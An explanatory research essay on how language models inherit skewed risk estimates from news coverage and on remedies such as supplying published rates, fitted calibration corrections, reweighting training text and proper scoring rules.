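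Liu and colleagues propose a method that leaves the model unchanged. It pauses partly written responses, makes extra copies of those that seem more likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate is still correct on average.

Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, then used the riskiest queries to predict the highest risk in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

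These rates apply only to the queries that researchers test. A rate for all users would also require a representative sample of what people ask, and a harmful response doesn't always lead to harm. But researchers could use measured rates to test for inherited skew in at least one area of AI risk. They could choose failures that get very different amounts of news coverage, measure how often a model produces each on a fixed set of queries, and ask other models to estimate those rates.

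### What incident reports would need to yield rates

Calculating how often AI causes harm in the outside world requires a clear definition of an incident, the share of incidents that people report, and the number of uses.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts as harm, and the time period. Loose definitions let companies avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes American state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting rules. Companies failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

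Mandatory reporting works best for serious harms that are easy to define, but current AI laws are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving certain systems. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. According to Mengesha and colleagues, none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. Wei and Heim say China and South Korea also have reporting rules for general-purpose AI.

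People are more willing to report lesser problems and near misses if they won't be punished for it. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system for American aviation. It removes names from reports, and regulators generally can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received over 2 million reports since 1975. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar system for railways, and Wei and Heim warn that AI developers may be equally reluctant. Even if a voluntary system is popular, researchers can't calculate a rate from it unless they know what share of incidents people report, and publicity can change that share, as it does for drug reactions.

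Counting uses may be the simplest of these steps, because developers already have much of the data. As an equivalent of miles driven, they could count the medical questions a chatbot answers or the tasks an AI agent attempts. OpenAI's figure for conversations about suicide made the chatbot estimate possible, but as of May 2026, Google had not published such a figure for Gemini.

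## Correcting the skew in answers and in training

A user can put a published failure rate in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have learned it. Few remedies for an inherited skew take less effort, and retraining the model takes the most. Most of the evidence about the remedies comes from other tasks, such as forecasting events or judging whether an answer is correct. None of the experiments below measured whether a remedy makes a model's errors depend less on coverage.

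### Supplying a reference figure

Reminding a model to think about base rates takes almost no effort but does little to improve its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models with 100 forecasting questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better, and the models averaged about 0.22. Asking first for the historical frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011, which could have been chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.030.

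A prompt that includes the failure rate, with its denominator, place and year, is better than a reminder, which can't supply a rate the model lacks. An example is "At this hospital, 10 of the 1,000 operations of this kind in 2025 failed." If the model has to adjust the rate for a particular patient, it should write out the arithmetic. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Of 1,000 patients, 9 sick and 99 healthy ones test positive, so a positive result means an 8.3% chance of disease. Jhang found that models came close to the exact answer on problems like this when they worked through the steps.

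Models can also use figures for similar cases when nobody has measured the case itself. *Scalable Delphi* adapts a method in which experts make estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasoning and revise, but uses a language model to play all the experts. To test accuracy, the researchers took three sets of cybersecurity tasks with published success rates for AI agents. They hid one rate at a time, showed the model the others, and had it estimate the missing one as five different experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They averaged the five estimates without the revision step.

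The estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other rates. The calibration error, which compares average estimates with average true rates among cases that received similar estimates, was only 1.6 to 4.1 points. The central estimates deserve more trust than the simulated experts' ranges, which contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

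The figures helped only because they were labeled with the names of the agents and tasks. When the researchers hid these names, the estimates for two of the three sets were negatively correlated with the true rates. A model whose estimates stay near the average of the visible rates would produce this result, because hiding a high rate lowers the average of the rest. A reference figure should therefore come with a description of the cases it covers.

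Models can misuse a correct figure when the question leaves the denominator unclear. In another test, the researchers gave the models a sheet listing the share of ransomware victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000), then asked how large the payment would be if the attackers had help from AI. Four of the five simulated experts for each model started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, including those in which nobody paid. When the question asked specifically for the amount per payment, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median.

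An automatic search can find the figure if it covers the right kind of source. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected Google's models to Data Commons, a large collection of public statistics. In one version, a model wrote a database query next to each statistic in its answer. When the database returned a number, that number was right about 58% of the time. The models' own numbers were right 5% of the time for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one.

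In another version, the model received whole tables before answering. It copied numbers from them correctly 99% of the time, but 6% to 20% of the conclusions it drew from those numbers were wrong. It also used the tables in only 24% to 29% of its answers, often because the database lacked the right data. Current models probably write better queries, but that doesn't help when nobody has measured the rate.

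Searching the news can make a skew worse, because articles add cases without giving the total number those cases came from. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small models on 500 questions from forecasting platforms, 15% of which turned out to be "yes". Adding news articles to the prompt raised the average forecast of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 33% to 49% and worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than any of the models, though nobody could have known the 15% rate in advance.

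Lu and Zhang also tried a version that told the model to emphasise base rates and discount speculative coverage. It lowered the average forecast from 49% to 39%. But this version also kept fewer articles, so the instruction may explain only part of the drop.

Search seems to help more recent models more often than it misleads them. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), retrieval corrected the forecasts on 41 questions and misled the models on 11. On another 76, about a quarter of the benchmark, the forecasts were poor with or without retrieval. Without search, models gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged, because it had held the rate many times in a row. After reading about a split vote and accelerating inflation, every model lowered its estimate to 30% or less, and the bank did raise the rate.

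In that case the news was a better guide than the historical frequency. But *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. A model that can search should probably first check a register for how often similar cases fail, then use the news to adjust that rate for what sets this case apart.

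If there is no published rate, even a small sample helps. *OpenEstimate* combined o4-mini's estimates with real observations. With five observations, the combination beat the observations alone about 70% of the time in all three fields. For health statistics, the advantage had disappeared by 30 observations.

Suppose a model puts the hospital's failure rate at 34%, and we give that estimate the weight of five operations, which is roughly what the benchmark found such estimates to be worth. If we then check 100 random operations and find one failure, the combined estimate is

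$$\frac{0.34\times 5+1}{5+100}\approx 2.6\%$$

A hundred real cases remove most of the skew, although here they would have been more accurate on their own.

### Dividing by the reporting ratio

When nobody can supply a rate, one can try to undo the skew by dividing the odds of failure in the text by the reporting ratio. At the hospital, the text suggests a 34% failure rate, which is equivalent to odds of about 0.51. Dividing by the reporting ratio of 50 gives odds of about 0.01, or a failure rate of about 1%.

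The correction requires an accurate reporting ratio. If the ratio is twice as high as it should be, the corrected rate for a rare failure will be half what it should be. Hardly anyone has measured these ratios, and one measured in one place may not hold elsewhere, because the share of failures that people report varies widely.

The method also assumes that the model has copied the whole skew. In this table, the true rate is always 1% and the true reporting ratio is 50.

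| Assumed ratio | Corrected rate if the model says 34% | If it says 5% | If it says 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

An estimate of 1% already accounts for the skew, perhaps because the model learned the published rate, so dividing its odds by 50 makes a correct answer fifty times too low. The same correction also worsens an estimate of 5%, which accounts for only part of the skew.

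The method suits continuation probabilities better than stated numbers. Continuation probabilities mainly reflect the training text, as Wagner and Abend explain. A stated number may also draw on published rates and post-training, so nobody can tell from the number alone how much of the skew remains.

People are also more likely to report severe failures than minor ones. Suppose that 2 of the hospital's 10 failures were deaths and 8 were minor, and that both deaths are among the 5 failures written up. Dividing by 50 still gives the right failure rate, 1%. But two of the five failures in the text are deaths, so a reader would put the risk of death at 0.4% when it is really 0.2%. To correct this, the reader needs a separate ratio for each kind of failure, here 100 for deaths and 37.5 for minor failures.

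Dividing by the ratio is still a proposal, and its best use may be to set limits on the true rate. If the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 500, the hospital's true failure rate could be between 4.8% and 0.1%. That range is too wide to guide a patient, but it shows that 34% is far too high.

### Fitting a correction on known risks

Researchers can also estimate a correction from risks whose rates they know.

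1. Collect risks with reliable rates and ask the model to estimate each one.
2. Set some of them aside, preferably whole subjects.
3. Fit a formula that turns the estimates for the remaining risks into their known rates.
4. Apply the formula to the risks set aside and see whether the errors shrink.

The usual formula, called Platt scaling, has two constants, *k* and *m*:

$$\text{corrected odds}=k\times(\text{stated odds})^{m}$$

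With *m* = 1 and *k* = 1/50, this amounts to dividing by a reporting ratio of 50. But because the constants come from data, the correction can allow for a model that has already discounted part of the skew. An *m* above 1 also spreads out estimates that are too close together.

This formula can't remove an error that depends on coverage, because it uses only the stated number. In the earlier example of 200 events, Platt scaling would change every 10% estimate to the same new number, although the heavily covered events happened less often than the others. To do better, the formula needs to include how much coverage a risk gets, or at least what kind of risk it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) similarly added a separate constant for each of nine question sources. Its model tended to be overconfident on questions from a prediction market and underconfident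 on those from an economic database.

One way to include coverage is to take the regression used to test for inherited skew and solve it for the true rate:

$$\log(\text{true rate})=\frac{\log(\text{estimate})-a-b\,\log(\text{coverage})}{g}$$

Dividing by *g* magnifies random errors when *g* is small. If random error doubles an estimate, the corrected rate will be about 4.4 times too high when *g* is 0.47, as in the 1970s data. It is safer to fit a new regression that predicts the true rate from the estimate and the coverage, because that gives noisy estimates less influence.

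Fitted corrections can work well on cases like those used to fit them. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102. For three models that the researchers had trained, the scores fell by only 0.001 to 0.007, which suggests that training had already removed most of the error that Platt scaling can fix.

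The same correction can do harm on a different task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had 13 models, most of them small, judge whether answers to eight kinds of task were correct. When they applied Platt scaling fitted on one kind of task to another, it did harm in 34% of cases. A simpler formula fitted on 16 known cases from the new task did harm in 9%. In *Pinocchio* (2026), about 100 known cases from an unfamiliar subject were enough to restore calibration, but not the system's lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

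A correction fitted on one benchmark sometimes loses little accuracy on another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had a Brier score of 0.1071 with a correction fitted on the same benchmark and 0.1104 with one fitted on a different benchmark. But *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a correction can transfer well from one dataset to another and badly in reverse, so testers have to check each case.

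Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new subject without either known outcomes from that subject or assumptions about how it relates to the subjects the method was fitted on. There are no known outcomes for human extinction, so a correction fitted on murders and plane crashes can't establish whether the 10% that models give for AI catastrophe is too high.

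### Changing the training text

Correcting a model's stated number does not change the model, so it may still give advice or write stories as though failure were common. Changing the training text might improve those outputs too. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a model's estimates of averages can be about as accurate as those from studies of people. One condition is that the training data are representative, and skewed reporting violates it. Yang also excludes safety-critical uses.

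One proposal is to give accounts of failure less weight in training. If each of the hospital's 5 failure accounts counted for a fiftieth as much as a success account, failures would make up 0.1 of a weighted total of 10, or 1%. Developers can weight text by subject. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *ToReMi*, sorted training text into topics and changed each topic's weight according to how badly the model was predicting it. The resulting model predicted most kinds of text better than one trained in the standard way, but its results on language tasks were mixed. It had only 124 million parameters, and the researchers did not ask it about risks.

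Reweighting to correct a skew would require a reporting ratio for every kind of event. It also can't restore cases that nobody wrote about, because there is no text to reweight. Afrin and Shihab show a similar limit on fitted corrections, where exact weights could make up for having the wrong mix of cases only if the data include every kind of case that matters.

Complete records would supply the missing cases. If developers added the hospital's register to the 14.9 accounts, with one line for each of the 1,000 operations, failures would make up 15 of 1,014.9 records, or about 1.5%. But the model might learn only that failures are rare in registers and keep predicting too many in stories.

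In *EHRAdapt*, Goncalves, Liu and Ray (2026) tested a version of this idea for predicting medical events. They trained additions to existing models on the health records of about 4 million patients, which included routine tests and appointments. The most common type of event appeared about 87.6 million times, and the median type about 20 times. Removing information from written descriptions of the events hurt predictions of rare events over ten times as much as predictions of the most frequent ones. An average over all events would have hidden this difference, because common events dominate the average.

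These additions also improved the diagnosis of rare diseases, so training on complete records can be useful. But the researchers did not ask for rates, and the records they used left out test results and outcomes, so a model couldn't have learned from them how often a treatment fails.

Developers could also add training documents that state rates in many different wordings, always with a denominator, place and year. This should help most with direct questions, because the documents supply the answer. It would not help with risks that nobody has measured, and the figures would go out of date.

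Researchers could also easily mistake memorisation for a broader improvement, because a model could learn 500 new rates and still misjudge every other risk as badly as before. A fair test would leave half of the known rates out of the added documents and check whether the model's estimates of those omitted rates improved. Adding such documents to correct inherited skew is still only a proposal.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

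Post-training could reward a model for stating accurate probabilities. *SanSi* (2026) explains that an ordinary reward for right answers doesn't do this, because it favours putting all the probability on the most likely option.

A proper scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened, in such a way that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) gives the stricter definition, under which no other statement does equally well. The Brier score meets it. If the true risk is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is

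$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the model's answer, *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. If an operation has a 1% risk, the expected penalty is 0.0099 for an answer of 1% and 0.1188 for an answer of 34%.

The Brier score barely penalises errors about rare risks, so a logarithmic penalty like the one used in pretraining is a better choice for them. For this operation, the average logarithmic penalty is 0.056 for stating 1% and 0.092 for stating 0.01%. The penalty for stating 0% is infinite if the operation ever fails.

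Researchers have tested such rewards on other tasks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) used them to train models to state their confidence in their answers. In *SanSi*, a reward that included the stated probability gave a calibration error of 0.064 to 0.093 in three training runs. Ordinary training on correct answers gave 0.079 to 0.100, and accuracy was about the same.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the Brier penalty to a 14-billion-parameter model's forecasts of real events. In one version, a missing forecast received a penalty of 0.25, the same as an answer of 50%. An honest forecast never has a higher expected penalty than this, so a model trained this way would gain nothing by withholding a frightening number.

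A proper scoring rule can't correct a skewed choice of cases. The pretraining penalty is already proper, yet a model trained with it still learns the 34% figure in the hospital example. If developers took their scored questions from the news, the model would learn the rates among newsworthy events, so the questions should come from a register or a random sample. When developers know the true rate, they can score the model's estimate by its ratio to that rate, which gives a clearer signal than the outcome of a single operation.

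### Why overestimating danger isn't always safer

It may seem safer to leave overestimates alone, since missing a danger often costs more than a false alarm. That is a good reason to take precautions against unlikely harms, but not to misstate how likely they are. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose extra monitoring after an operation costs $200 and would prevent $100,000 of harm if there is a failure. It is worth paying for whenever the risk of failure is above 0.2%, so an accurate estimate of 1% already justifies it.

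When every option carries some risk, exaggerating the risk of one can lead people to choose a more dangerous option. If a disease kills 10% of untreated patients and the operation kills 1%, a patient who hears that the operation kills 34% may refuse it and face ten times the risk of death. Similarly, an agency that relied on estimates inflated by news coverage could spend too much on preventing homicide and too little on diabetes.

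Hidden safety margins also multiply. If a model raises a risk of 1 in 1,000 tenfold to be safe, and a doctor who doesn't know this does the same, the patient hears 1 in 10.

Uncertainty about a rate can justify more precaution, but the model should state that uncertainty. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, someone who wants to minimise expected losses should use the average, 1.55%, while someone more cautious might plan for 3%. Neither can make that choice if the model gives only one deliberately high number. Similarly, a person who thinks an AI catastrophe would be an immense loss can justify costly precautions even if its probability is 1% rather than 10%.

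### Corrections that go too far

A correction that helps with one set of questions can be too strong for another. Models' estimates are often too close to 50%, so forecasters sometimes move them towards 0% or 100% with a fixed formula. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a standard adjustment worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The average loss was small, but the same formula would reduce a risk estimate of 1% to 0.035%, nearly thirty times lower.

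If a model had learned from glowing reviews to underestimate how often Advil fails, as people did in the study described earlier, a correction designed for over-reported disasters would push its estimate further in the wrong direction. Dividing the odds by 50 would turn an estimate of 7%, already too low, into 0.15%.

Warning a model that its sources may be wrong can also make it trust them too little. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from, partly from another participant's report. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the models did not know this. Warning them that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they treated a report as worthless.

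Feedback worked better than the warning. When the models learned after each of twelve rounds whether the report had been true, the gap in trust between reporters described as Black and those described as white nearly disappeared in four of five set-ups. Although the experiment was about bias against people and not about news, it suggests that a model told that the news exaggerates might ignore real warnings, and that feedback on outcomes could better teach it how much to discount news reports.

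Accounts of failure also teach a model how things go wrong. A crash investigation describes the warning signs, the sequence of mistakes and the repairs that followed, none of which appear in a table of accident rates. Giving such accounts a fiftieth of their normal weight could correct the apparent failure rate but lose much of that knowledge. Zhu and colleagues suspect a similar loss in *ToReMi*, where lowering the weight of some topics may have left the model with too few difficult but informative examples. Adding complete records or published rates seems less risky because it leaves the accounts of failure in place.

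### Checking a corrected model

Testers should compare the original and corrected models on risks that played no part in the correction.

1. **Repeat the coverage test.** The effect of coverage, *b*, should move towards zero without becoming clearly negative. The effect of the true rate, *g*, should move towards 1, or at least not fall.

2. **Include under-reported failures.** Ineffective painkillers and failed diets belong in the test alongside murders and plane crashes. Otherwise, a correction that lowered every estimate could look like a success.

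3. **Check that the model still separates high risks from low ones.** In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), recalibration often cut the calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but the model nearly lost the ability to tell cases apart. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be well calibrated and of little use to any of them.

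4. **Check the ranges.** A 90% range should hold the true rate about 90% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) provides 500 questions for fitting a correction to ranges and another 500 for testing it. They ask for rough quantities in science and everyday life, so testers would still need to add questions about risk.

5. **Test knowledge of failures.** Give both models descriptions of real incidents that neither saw in training, and ask for the likely cause, the warning signs and what to do next. Experts should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The models should also list the possible complications of various operations, because a model that has learned that a complication is rare may stop mentioning it.

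6. **Look beyond stated numbers.** Have both models give advice and continue stories about the same risks.

If the corrected model gives more accurate rates but misses complications that the original model identified, developers could keep the original and use search to supply the rates.
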